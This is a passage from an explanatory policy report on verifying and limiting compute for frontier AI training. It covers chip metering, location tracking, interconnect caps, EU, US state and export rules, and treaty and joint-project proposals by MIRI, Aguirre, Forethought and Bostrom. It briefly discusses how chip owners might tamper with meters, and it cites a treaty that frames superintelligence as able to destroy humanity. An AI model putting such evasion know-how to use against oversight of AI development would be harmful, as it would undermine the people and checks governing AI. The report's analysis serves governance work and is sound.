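Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimate that setting up and running several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. Software versions of the method could work on existing chips, but versions that resist a determined owner need more research. The method reveals where a chip is, which can be sensitive, but not what it is doing or who is using it over the internet.

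### Metering a chip's use

A metered chip would count its operations in a running total that the owner could not reset. At set times it would sign the total and send it to the reviewer, who would add up the figures from every chip. If the company spread the first tranche evenly across the 200,000 chips, each would report 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

In a stricter version, called offline licensing, each chip would work only while it had a valid licence. The board could give every chip a signed allowance of 5 × 10²⁰ operations. The chip would subtract each operation from its allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until the board issued another. One design would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed. These allowances would let the board enforce a tranche directly instead of trusting the company to stop. But the chip would count operations from approved and unapproved runs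 alike, so the board would still need the logs to know which model the company had trained.

Some of the hardware needed to check how compute is used already exists. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, memory use and network traffic, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them. They might be good enough for a cooperative company. For less cooperative owners, one proposal is to scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another is to put a separate processor in a sealed case to supervise the chip.

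Ansari reports that nobody has built a working prototype of a secure meter. The most detailed estimate is that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and then about four more years would pass before enough chips had one. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed even more widely about hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

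How secure the meter must be depends on who might cheat. Ansari argues that it is secure enough against a company if tampering costs more than complying, and against a state if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. This seems reasonable, since no chip can be perfectly safe from an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

A meter would reveal less than a log because it reports a total without naming the project. Some chips have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that in principle could prove a run stayed below a limit without showing anyone the model. The versions Ansari reviewed did not yet work across many GPUs, so they could not cover a frontier run.

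### Limiting how many chips can be connected

Frontier training needs fast links between chips, so an authority could limit the size of a run by limiting those links. It would approve a fixed set of chips that may work together. Chips in the set would communicate at full speed, while the hardware would hold any other link to a much lower speed, which one US proposal put at under 1 gigabyte per second. When two chips connect, each would check the other's identity and encrypt the traffic between them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that this approach could also protect a model from theft.

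A 10²⁷ FLOP run that takes 145 days on 200,000 chips would take almost eight years on a single set if each set contained 10,000 chips. The reviewer would learn how the company had arranged its cluster, but not what the cluster was running.

No chip has such a limit today, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. No published analysis shows which speed would prevent frontier training while still allowing ordinary scientific computing. Training spread over many sites could also weaken any check that depends on finding or limiting one large cluster.

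*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining fixed sets with hardware caps on FLOP, a worldwide registry of chips and reviews of compute logs. The combination makes sense, because a registry can show where chips went and logs what they did. The log reviews could begin now, but the hardware caps would have to wait for new chips.

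### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The US Chip Security Act would put some location checks into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The version the committee approved would not force manufacturers to build location tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some security mechanism that is already feasible when the law passes, according to the text Rehman quotes. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

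The methods under discussion were inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the requirements, said in November that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

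By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Act would do little for a board that reviews frontier projects in the US, because it doesn't cover chips that stay in the country, including those at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. It also concerns where a chip is, not which model it is training.

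Nvidia already has a tool for locating chips, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings on power, temperature, utilisation and faults to a service Nvidia runs. The tool estimates location from these readings and from network delays. On the two newest generations of chip, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 and published the program's code so that customers can inspect it (NVIDIA, 2026).

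When the tool launched in December 2025, it was voluntary and could not switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that smugglers could decline to install it. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to install it if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. At that point the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is about half the number of chips the single run in the example would use.

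The requirement improves on a voluntary tool, but it is too early to know how well it works. Nvidia has not announced a start date or a method for checking locations during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. The utilisation readings would be more useful to a compute board than the location, and a company could agree to share them with its auditor without any new law.

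### The smallest sufficient set of checks

The checks a reviewer needs depend on how far it can trust the owner and whether it has approved hardware or a run. The sets below leave out any check that would only confirm what another has already established.

| Reviewer | To check a hardware limit | To check a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Contracts and an independent count of chips | Job logs that an outside auditor can read directly, and a protected channel for staff |
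| National regulator | Reports from chip sellers and data-centre owners, with surprise counts | The developer's declaration, matching records from the provider or owner, and a right to audit logs on site |
| Treaty body | A chip registry, a search for undeclared sites, and short-notice inspections | All of these, plus inspectors with access to logs, or secure meters once they exist |

A company board can already make all of these checks. Its directors can demand the company's records, so the board has little need for satellite images or special chips. The auditor should take the logs directly from the system that assigns jobs, because managers who want a run to continue could otherwise choose which records the board sees.

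A national regulator deals with companies that may want to hide something, but it can fine them and enter their buildings. Comparing a developer's figures with those of a separate cloud provider takes little effort and would expose many false declarations. Where the developer owns the data centre, both sets of figures come from the same company, so the regulator should inspect more often. Power readings can help it choose which sites to visit.

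A treaty body would need the most thorough checks, because a government might help its own companies cheat. Inspectors could start counting chips at declared sites as soon as states let them in, but they would be less sure of finding undeclared sites. To check a limit on training runs, foreign inspectors would have to read companies' logs, which governments would probably resist, or wait for secure meters. On the estimates above, enough chips might have those meters in about six to eight years. A treaty that had to start sooner would be easier to verify if it limited chips rather than training runs.

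## Reporting duties, licences and permits in force

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the US requires approval before training an AI model, however large the run, and neither do the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Those laws make developers report or publish information, or submit to audits. US export officials can block chip shipments, and state and local authorities can block data centres, but none of them has to consider how dangerous the models trained on that hardware would be.

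China regulates AI releases more strictly than the US or the EU does. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before publicly releasing a service that could sway public opinion. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so they do not cover training.

### The EU's duty to notify

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

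The guidelines also explain which models count as general-purpose. As a first test, the Commission asks whether training took more than 10²³ FLOP and whether the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A chess program or weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP fails that test. A specialised tool for designing proteins would presumably fall outside the rules too, however much compute was used to train it.

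The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that the model will pass it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an official online copy of that part of the Act. The second condition matters more because it can set an earlier deadline. The company with 100,000 chips and a planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pass the EU threshold on day 3, so the first condition alone would set the deadline at day 17. But the company knows the size of the run long before it starts. Large training runs need an "upfront allocation of compute resources", which lets developers forecast whether they will pass the threshold, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The two weeks can therefore begin when managers assign the chips.

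This gives the Commission earlier notice than any American law now does, but the company can start training the same day, without waiting for a reply. It can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

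It is less clear whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Yet the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers to notify the Commission "when developing" a model with systemic risk. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe should clearly notify early, but one that plans to keep the model for its own research has a better argument for not notifying. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point, because the Commission's guidance is not binding. The uncertainty is serious because several of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

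The Commission has had enforcement powers over these duties since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask the developer to reduce a risk, which might include pausing further training. But it must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern, so it can't make this request before there is a model to evaluate. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

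### State laws in the US

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and how they secure model weights. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

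These large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are useful because they cover models before release. But a 90-day run could begin and end between two summaries, and the law doesn't require separate notice of it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

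The largest fine is $1 million per violation. Running 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs that much every five hours, so the fine alone would not make a frontier developer delay a run. Bad publicity might, and so might the law's protection for employees who report dangers, because those employees could reveal that a company was ignoring its own framework.

Senate Bill 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required more of developers before training. A developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely, but no official would have had to approve the plan before the run started. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone would use them in risky settings.

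New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced that ban with disclosure requirements. Registration identifies the large developers to the state but does not require them to get approval for individual training runs.

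Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds safety audits to these published plans and incident reports. California has since passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary. Audits may be the most valuable of these duties for a review board, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its framework instead of just reading it, though an auditor who finds a fault can only report it and can't stop a run.

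### Federal rules, past and present

Unlike any of these state laws, Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations. The government would have learned about the hardware whether or not the owner planned a training run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter and asking about plans for the following six months, but the order was revoked before the department finished the rule.

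Nothing binding has replaced it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before public release. By the time a model is close to release, its developer has already used the compute. The White House accord of September is also voluntary. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as covering internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

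### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, is the only part of the US government that decides case by case who may have large amounts of compute. Its rule on remote access, which relies on the customer checks described earlier, took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the agency's announcement (BIS (2026)).

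A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

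989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The figure is the same for 8-bit numbers, so the threshold does not depend on precision, unlike one set in plain FLOP/s. Reaching it takes fewer chips if they are newer. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) estimates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would be enough.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of about twenty other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted. The rule also covers indirect customers. For example, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a Singaporean company is renting its chips to train models for a Chinese one, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

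The threshold applies to how much compute restricted companies get, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without passing the threshold, while a site with 1,000 would pass it by renting them all to that company. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 each, each is below the threshold, but their combined 15.8 million TPP is above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule is unclear on whether to add them together.

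A data centre operator can also need a licence without buying anything new. If it bought its chips for European customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator is liable even if somebody else imported the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is unusual, because most hardware controls end at delivery. A board with budget authority could likewise treat a major change of use as a new request.

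### Deadlines, exceptions and legal doubts

The rule has no exemption for existing customers. A data centre that already provides "significant" compute to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but the rule applies in the meantime.

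ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will consider each on its merits, but has not named the factors it will weigh. It also describes BIS as remarkably slow. If BIS has not answered by the February deadline, the data centre loses its authority to continue. Delay therefore has the same effect as refusal, which protects the purpose of the rule, but applicants cannot know in advance what evidence would help them.

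The main exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A data centre needs no licence if it provides compute only for these systems and the supplier reports the arrangement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the definition, which requires the company to use the tool for nothing else. The same chips can train a language model or rank videos, so BIS would need usage records to enforce this restriction. Katten also found that the rule's preamble contradicts the exception by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

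The rule may face a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It then supported the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress that would have given it power over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule without the act. BIS says part of the restriction has existed since 2023 and encourages companies that broke it to report themselves.

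ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute through foreign data centres. The share is about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s, among clusters that could train the most advanced models. In its model, each tenth of this rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The estimate depends heavily on how strictly BIS enforces the rule and how much compute reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries, so ChinaTalk treats its figures as illustrative.

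### A licence based on nationality

The export rule shows that a government can license large amounts of compute, but its test has little to do with a project's risk. A British company could rent 100,000 chips in Norway and carry out the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run without anyone needing a licence under the remote-access provision. If a Chinese manufacturer wanted 800 H100s in the same building to look for faulty car parts, its supplier would need a licence. Yet a Chinese company could rent a large cluster in Virginia without one, because the rule does not cover data centres inside the US. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

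A separate part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS fears that buyers there might pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among companies that the US has already approved.

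BIS had used its power over hardware on a large scale even before this rule. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action, according to ChinaTalk. The applications covered more than ten times as many chips as the example company has. BIS returned them without examining a model, and no board that reviews training runs has refused anything comparable.

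In January 2026 BIS also began to consider some exports of less powerful chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). One condition, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers. If US customers received 400,000 of a chip, customers in China and Macau could receive up to 200,000 between them. The cap rises with US demand, so it limits China's share without fixing a maximum total.

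The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. One exception would have let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 advanced chips, a year without a licence. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS has removed that control along with the tiers, so the federal government no longer has a binding rule that depends on a model's training compute.

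### Permits for buildings and electricity

Authorities that have nothing to do with AI can also stop a frontier data centre. Depending on the site, a builder may need local planning consent, a connection to the grid, a water supply and a permit for emissions from its own generators. Refusal of any one of these can end the project and usually comes before the company has installed its chips, so these authorities hold something close to budget authority over the site.

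New York has a one-year freeze on new data centres, with a threshold of 50 megawatts. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip used in earlier examples, 50 megawatts would power about 40,000 H100s, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten weeks. The company with 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts, so it would have to build elsewhere, wait, or divide the chips among three sites of about 42 megawatts each. Dividing them would not avoid the freeze if the state added linked sites together, as BIS does.

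In Texas the pause applies to electricity grid connections. This could affect frontier projects more than New York's freeze, because Texas already has some of the largest sites, including OpenAI's in Abilene. A developer that cannot get a connection may generate its own power, but it then needs another authority's approval. In July 2025, for example, the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, permitted xAI to run 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre.

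The officials who make these decisions consider electricity, water, noise, pollution and whether residents will accept the building. They would treat two sites of the same size the same way even if one served online shoppers and the other trained the world's most capable model. A freeze also does not affect existing chips.

Even so, a permit could help a safety board a little. It could require the owner to report power use or admit inspectors, which would help the board check the size of a cluster. A planning office would probably need new legal powers before it could ask what the owner was training, and few such offices have staff who could judge the answer. Moratoria may also push projects to places with less oversight. They are a poor way to make AI development safer, although they may be a reasonable response to a shortage of power or water.

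### How large a cluster each rule reaches

The table converts each trigger into an equivalent number of H100s. For training totals, it assumes a 90-day run at a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation. For cluster capacity, it uses the same peak speed without adjusting for utilisation. It uses 15,832 TPP per chip for exports and 1.25 kilowatts per chip for electricity.

| Instrument | Trigger | Approximate size in H100s | Duty | Who can refuse | Status |
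|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP of training | 3,200 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | Nobody before training; the Commission can seek withdrawal from the market | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | 32,000 | Publish a framework, report incidents and internal risks | Nobody | In force since January 2026 |
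| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, for large developers | 32,000 | Register, publish a framework, report incidents | Nobody | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier development | – | Safety audits | Nobody | Enacted |
| US order of June 2026 | Release of a frontier model | – | None; review is voluntary | Nobody | Current |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP for restricted companies | 758 | Get a licence | BIS | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
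| New York freeze | 50 megawatts | 40,000 | Wait or build elsewhere | The state | One year |
| Texas grid pause | New connection to the grid | – | Wait for a connection | Grid authorities | Current |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 32,000, or 100,000 for the cluster | Report | Nobody | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 32,000 | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training | Nobody before training | Vetoed September 2024 |
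| AI Diffusion Rule, small-order exception | More than 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 1,700 | Get a licence | BIS | Repealed November 2026 |

The number of chips needed to reach a training compute threshold depends heavily on how long the training run lasts. About 790 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and the remote-access rule begins at close to that number of chips. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days would take about 96,000 H100s.

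## International caps and jointly run projects

A limit on compute in one country achieves little if companies can train elsewhere or a foreign rival carries on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US stopped advancing AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped together without restricting other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Some writers therefore want a limit that binds every country. Others would let development continue, but in a project or company that many countries partly own.

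### A treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and published their draft treaty in November 2025. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the US and China would ban large training runs until researchers know how to make such systems safe, which the authors think could take decades. The rules depend on the size of the run:

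- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist when the treaty starts, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP.

The company with 100,000 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Its planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 300 times the 10²⁴ limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of those models have public weights that nobody can recall, so people could go on using them.

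For a run that needs approval, the developer's government must first give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then each approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes, and the draft doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal. An inspector could block a foreign competitor's harmless model, and the other country's inspector could retaliate. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices from the site, but they would still learn a lot about how a rival trains its models.

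The treaty would also require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s to a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions, a cluster that size would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who hid one could therefore avoid the approval process but could hardly break the ban. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Current chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay at the declared sites.

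The most controversial part is a ban on some research, meant mainly to stop better algorithms from making the limit less effective. The draft prohibits or controls work on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit useful. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, about 5,000 of whom work at the top AI companies. They concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

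The draft sets no limit on inference. In August 2025 it took the view that existing models could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to believe now that AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The draft accepts that once models can automate a large part of AI research, a treaty has to control their use as well as their training.

### Changing the limit and punishing a breach

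An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would run the coalition and could act only if both countries agreed. The head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction or any increase. Other states could join the treaty and recommend amendments, but the Council would decide whether to adopt them. Many governments would probably refuse to sign a treaty that two other countries could amend on their own.

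Suppose satellite images suggest that a member country has an undeclared cluster. A worried government would proceed as follows:

1. It notifies the suspected country, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, it asks the Council for an inspection. Inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
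3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
4. Protective actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, governments should try sanctions and the UN Security Council first.

This might work against a small state. It would work much less well against the US or China, because the draft requires both to agree even to an inspection, with no exception when one of them is the suspect. The accuser would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on its right to take protective actions without the Council's prior approval. The other members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after its data centres were bombed.

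A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Companies would still decide how much hardware to buy, but the coalition would have to approve every transfer of chips, with a presumption in favour of sales between members. The Council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, which would give it a form of budget authority over the whole industry. The draft gives no figure for the limit and no method for dividing the chips among projects.

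### A higher cap, with permission to keep computing

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal, and so would the 10²⁷ FLOP run on 200,000 chips, which would be right at the limit. Aguirre would also limit inference to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for any one AI system, so that it doesn't run too fast for people to control. That limit equals the peak speed of the company's entire 100,000-chip cluster.

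The US president would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap, and could lift the pause if other countries refused to do the same. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency and the member states would agree on the cap, and could lower it as algorithms improved or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

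Clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 of the chips in the example, would also need regularly renewed permission from a remote "governor". The chips would stop when their permission ran out, as in the offline licensing described earlier. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips, but Aguirre notes that several parties could share the role, with a minimum number of them required to sign each permission.

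If each permission lasted a day, the company's 100,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the company needed another, and the whole run would need about 87 permissions. A regulator that became worried could stop the run by declining to sign the next permission, without having to issue an order. This is closer to budget authority than a licence is, since the regulator can idle the chips whatever the company wants to use them for. The company could still buy as many chips as it liked, though it would probably buy fewer if it doubted that it could use them.

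Aguirre believes that today's chips have the hardware for a first version. Ansari found that nobody has built a secure meter, which suggests that this version would work only if the chips' owners did not try hard to defeat it. That may be enough for American companies but probably not for an agreement between the US and China.

Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms would also make the cap less effective. Lowering it would require the consent of the countries that would lose the most from a lower cap.

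### A project that several governments own

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a shared venture that would buy the compute itself. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents the proposal as tentative and unfinished. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The venture would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to own and run communications satellites together.

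The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay for the project in proportion to their shares.

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would receive some of its profits and access to its models if they had neither trained above that limit without permission nor attacked a member. Countries that had done either would lose all AI-related trade.

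The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, in which case the American share would be at least $520 billion. Half the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres with a kill switch, to prevent the US from taking over the project once it had AGI.

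Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, which the US would hold alone. More important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main text, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights. Buying chips and starting a training run are not on the list. The project would have full authority over its own compute budget, but under these rules the US would exercise that authority. The other members' strongest check would be a safety policy for development, which needs a two-thirds vote.

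Even that check is uncertain. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the requirement that the founders agree separately, and companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass every decision alone. The version in the main text is safer because the US would still need five other founders to agree.

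Forethought and MIRI disagree mainly about how much a lead over rivals would help. Forethought is willing to let larger runs bring AGI sooner, because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for a few months at the most dangerous points. Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that anyone, including an international body, could learn to align a superintelligence in the time available. Pausing for a few months would help if the remaining safety problems are small and well understood, but would be of little use if solving them would take decades.

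### Companies with shareholders around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies. One or more of them would sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including in rival countries, and would follow the rules of the government where they are based. Bostrom thinks governments could adopt this model quickly because it roughly resembles the present situation.

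In his main example, a single American company leads. Any one foreign country and its citizens could own perhaps 20% of it. The US government could still block a product, or halt the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder, but this would also make it harder for the US to enforce a halt.

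The company's directors and managers would keep authority over the budget, and shareholders could influence it only by electing directors. Their influence would depend on the type of share they held. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with 1,000, though he says these numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely. Selling shares to the public does not necessarily spread votes widely, as the voting control of Anthropic's co-founders shows.

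The model sets no limit on compute, although governments could add one. Bostrom's main argument for the model is practical. Investors abroad would have a reason to want the company to succeed, and courts already know how to protect shareholders, whereas nobody has tested a treaty organisation for AGI. He also argues that government ownership is less inclusive than it sounds, because an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect less hostility between countries, but they do not make a dangerous training run less likely. That risk would still depend on the host government's rules. If there were several companies, one that turned down a harmful product might only leave the profit to a competitor.

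### Trading permits under a cap

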